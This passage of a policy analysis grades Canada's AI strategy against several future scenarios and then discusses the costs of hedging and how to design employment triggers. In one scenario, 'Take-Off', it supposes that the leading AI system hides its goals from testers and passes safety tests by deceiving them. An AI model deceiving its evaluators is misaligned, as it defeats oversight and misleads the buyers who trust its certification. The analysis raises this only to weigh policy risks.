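| Public supercomputer | Works: useful for ordinary science, though firms can rent cheaply | Partly: ideal for open models, but conflict in East Asia may delay the chips | Works: domestic capacity is valuable when compute is scarce | Partly: open models are about 18 months behind | Partly: leading developers no longer release weights, so it runs older models |
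| Safety measures | Works: the main harms are fakes, scams and faulty agents | Fails: attackers use open models that ignore labels and laws | Works: allies share standards, and the institute can help to apply them | Partly: systems behave, but misuse persists and Canada has little influence on suppliers | Fails: the leading system hides its goals from testers |

Adoption support and job creation fail in the same two futures. Both depend on employers using AI mainly to help workers, so one can't make up for the other's failure. A government that wanted to spread its risks would pair adoption support with a policy that helps if workers lose their jobs, such as a reserve for income support.

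*Transformation Economy* would also be hard to recognise from the strategy's main target, 60 percent AI adoption. In that GO-Science scenario, most businesses use AI by 2030, so Canada could reach the target years early. Ministers watching the adoption rate would see success just as young people stopped finding work. The adoption rate is a poor signpost on its own because it could be just as high in a much happier future.

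The supercomputer is the most robust of the four because researchers could use it in every scenario, but it doesn't protect Canada against much. In *Take-Off*, Canada would get limited access to the best systems several months late, as a member of the Five Eyes alliance, and having its own computer would not change that. The machine may also open after the period the scenarios cover. By then officials will know far more about how AI has developed, so it would make sense to build the site and power supply first and buy the chips in stages.

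The safety measures do worst where the models are open or deceptive. Canada could do better in *Open Frontier* by spending more on defending hospitals, utilities and government networks, because those defences help whichever model an attacker uses. Its strategy includes applied research on cyber defence but puts more emphasis on the trust label. In *Take-Off* a label could even do harm, because buyers would trust a system that had passed its tests by deceiving the testers.

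These grades are judgements, and another analyst might change several. For instance, someone who thought Canadian firms badly needed help with scarce compute could grade adoption support as working in *Augmented Growth*. GO-Science wrote the scenarios for Britain. They have no probabilities, so failure in two of the five does not mean a 40 percent chance of failure.

### What hedging costs

Preparing for several futures takes money away from preparing for the one a government thinks most likely. Canada's $1 billion for adoption loans and grants already comes to less than $2,500 for each new business the government hopes will adopt AI. Moving a fifth of that into a reserve for displaced workers would bring it below $2,000. If AI then helped most workers, the reserve would have sat unused while firms went without that support. This loss is modest, but a government that hedged against every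 scenario in the table could end up with programmes too small to work in any of them.

Investors also need governments to be predictable. Canada is counting on private partners to put tens of billions of dollars into data centres that will take years to pay for themselves. If ministers announced that they would reconsider the plan whenever the pace of AI progress changed, the partners would want a higher return or better guarantees. The government can limit this problem by exempting signed contracts from reviews. Grants and training courses are better suited to review, because officials renew them regularly anyway and few large investments depend on them.

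Defining a good trigger is harder. Suppose Canada decided to act when young people's employment in AI-exposed industries fell by 15 percent relative to other workers'. Based on Meng and Chen's American figures, a trigger like this would probably have gone off around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, for reasons unrelated to AI.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI will cause serious displacement, and that the trigger would go off in 80 percent of such cases but also in 20 percent of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is

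(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

Since older workers also lost jobs in those recessions, the government could require that their employment hold steady before the trigger applies. If that cut false alarms from 20 to 5 percent without missing more real cases, an alarm would be correct 80 percent of the time. Because one alarm in five would still be wrong, the first response should be cheap and reversible, such as extending benefits for six months, rather than a permanent new tax.

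Governments can also ignore a trigger when it is inconvenient. Under the EU's budget rules, a deficit above 3 percent of GDP was supposed to start a procedure that could end in sanctions. After France and Germany both broke the limit, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003. The limit was clear, but the ministers responsible for enforcing it included those of France and Germany.

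Automatic responses are harder to avoid. A 1970 US law adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefit in a state without anyone having to decide that a recession has begun. The extra weeks become available when the share of insured workers claiming benefit averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Canada could write a similar rule for AI, using employment among young people instead of benefit claims, since graduates who have never had a job often can't claim. A low enough figure from Statistics Canada would release money from the reserve for longer placements and income support, without a new decision by the minister who had promised 250,000 jobs.
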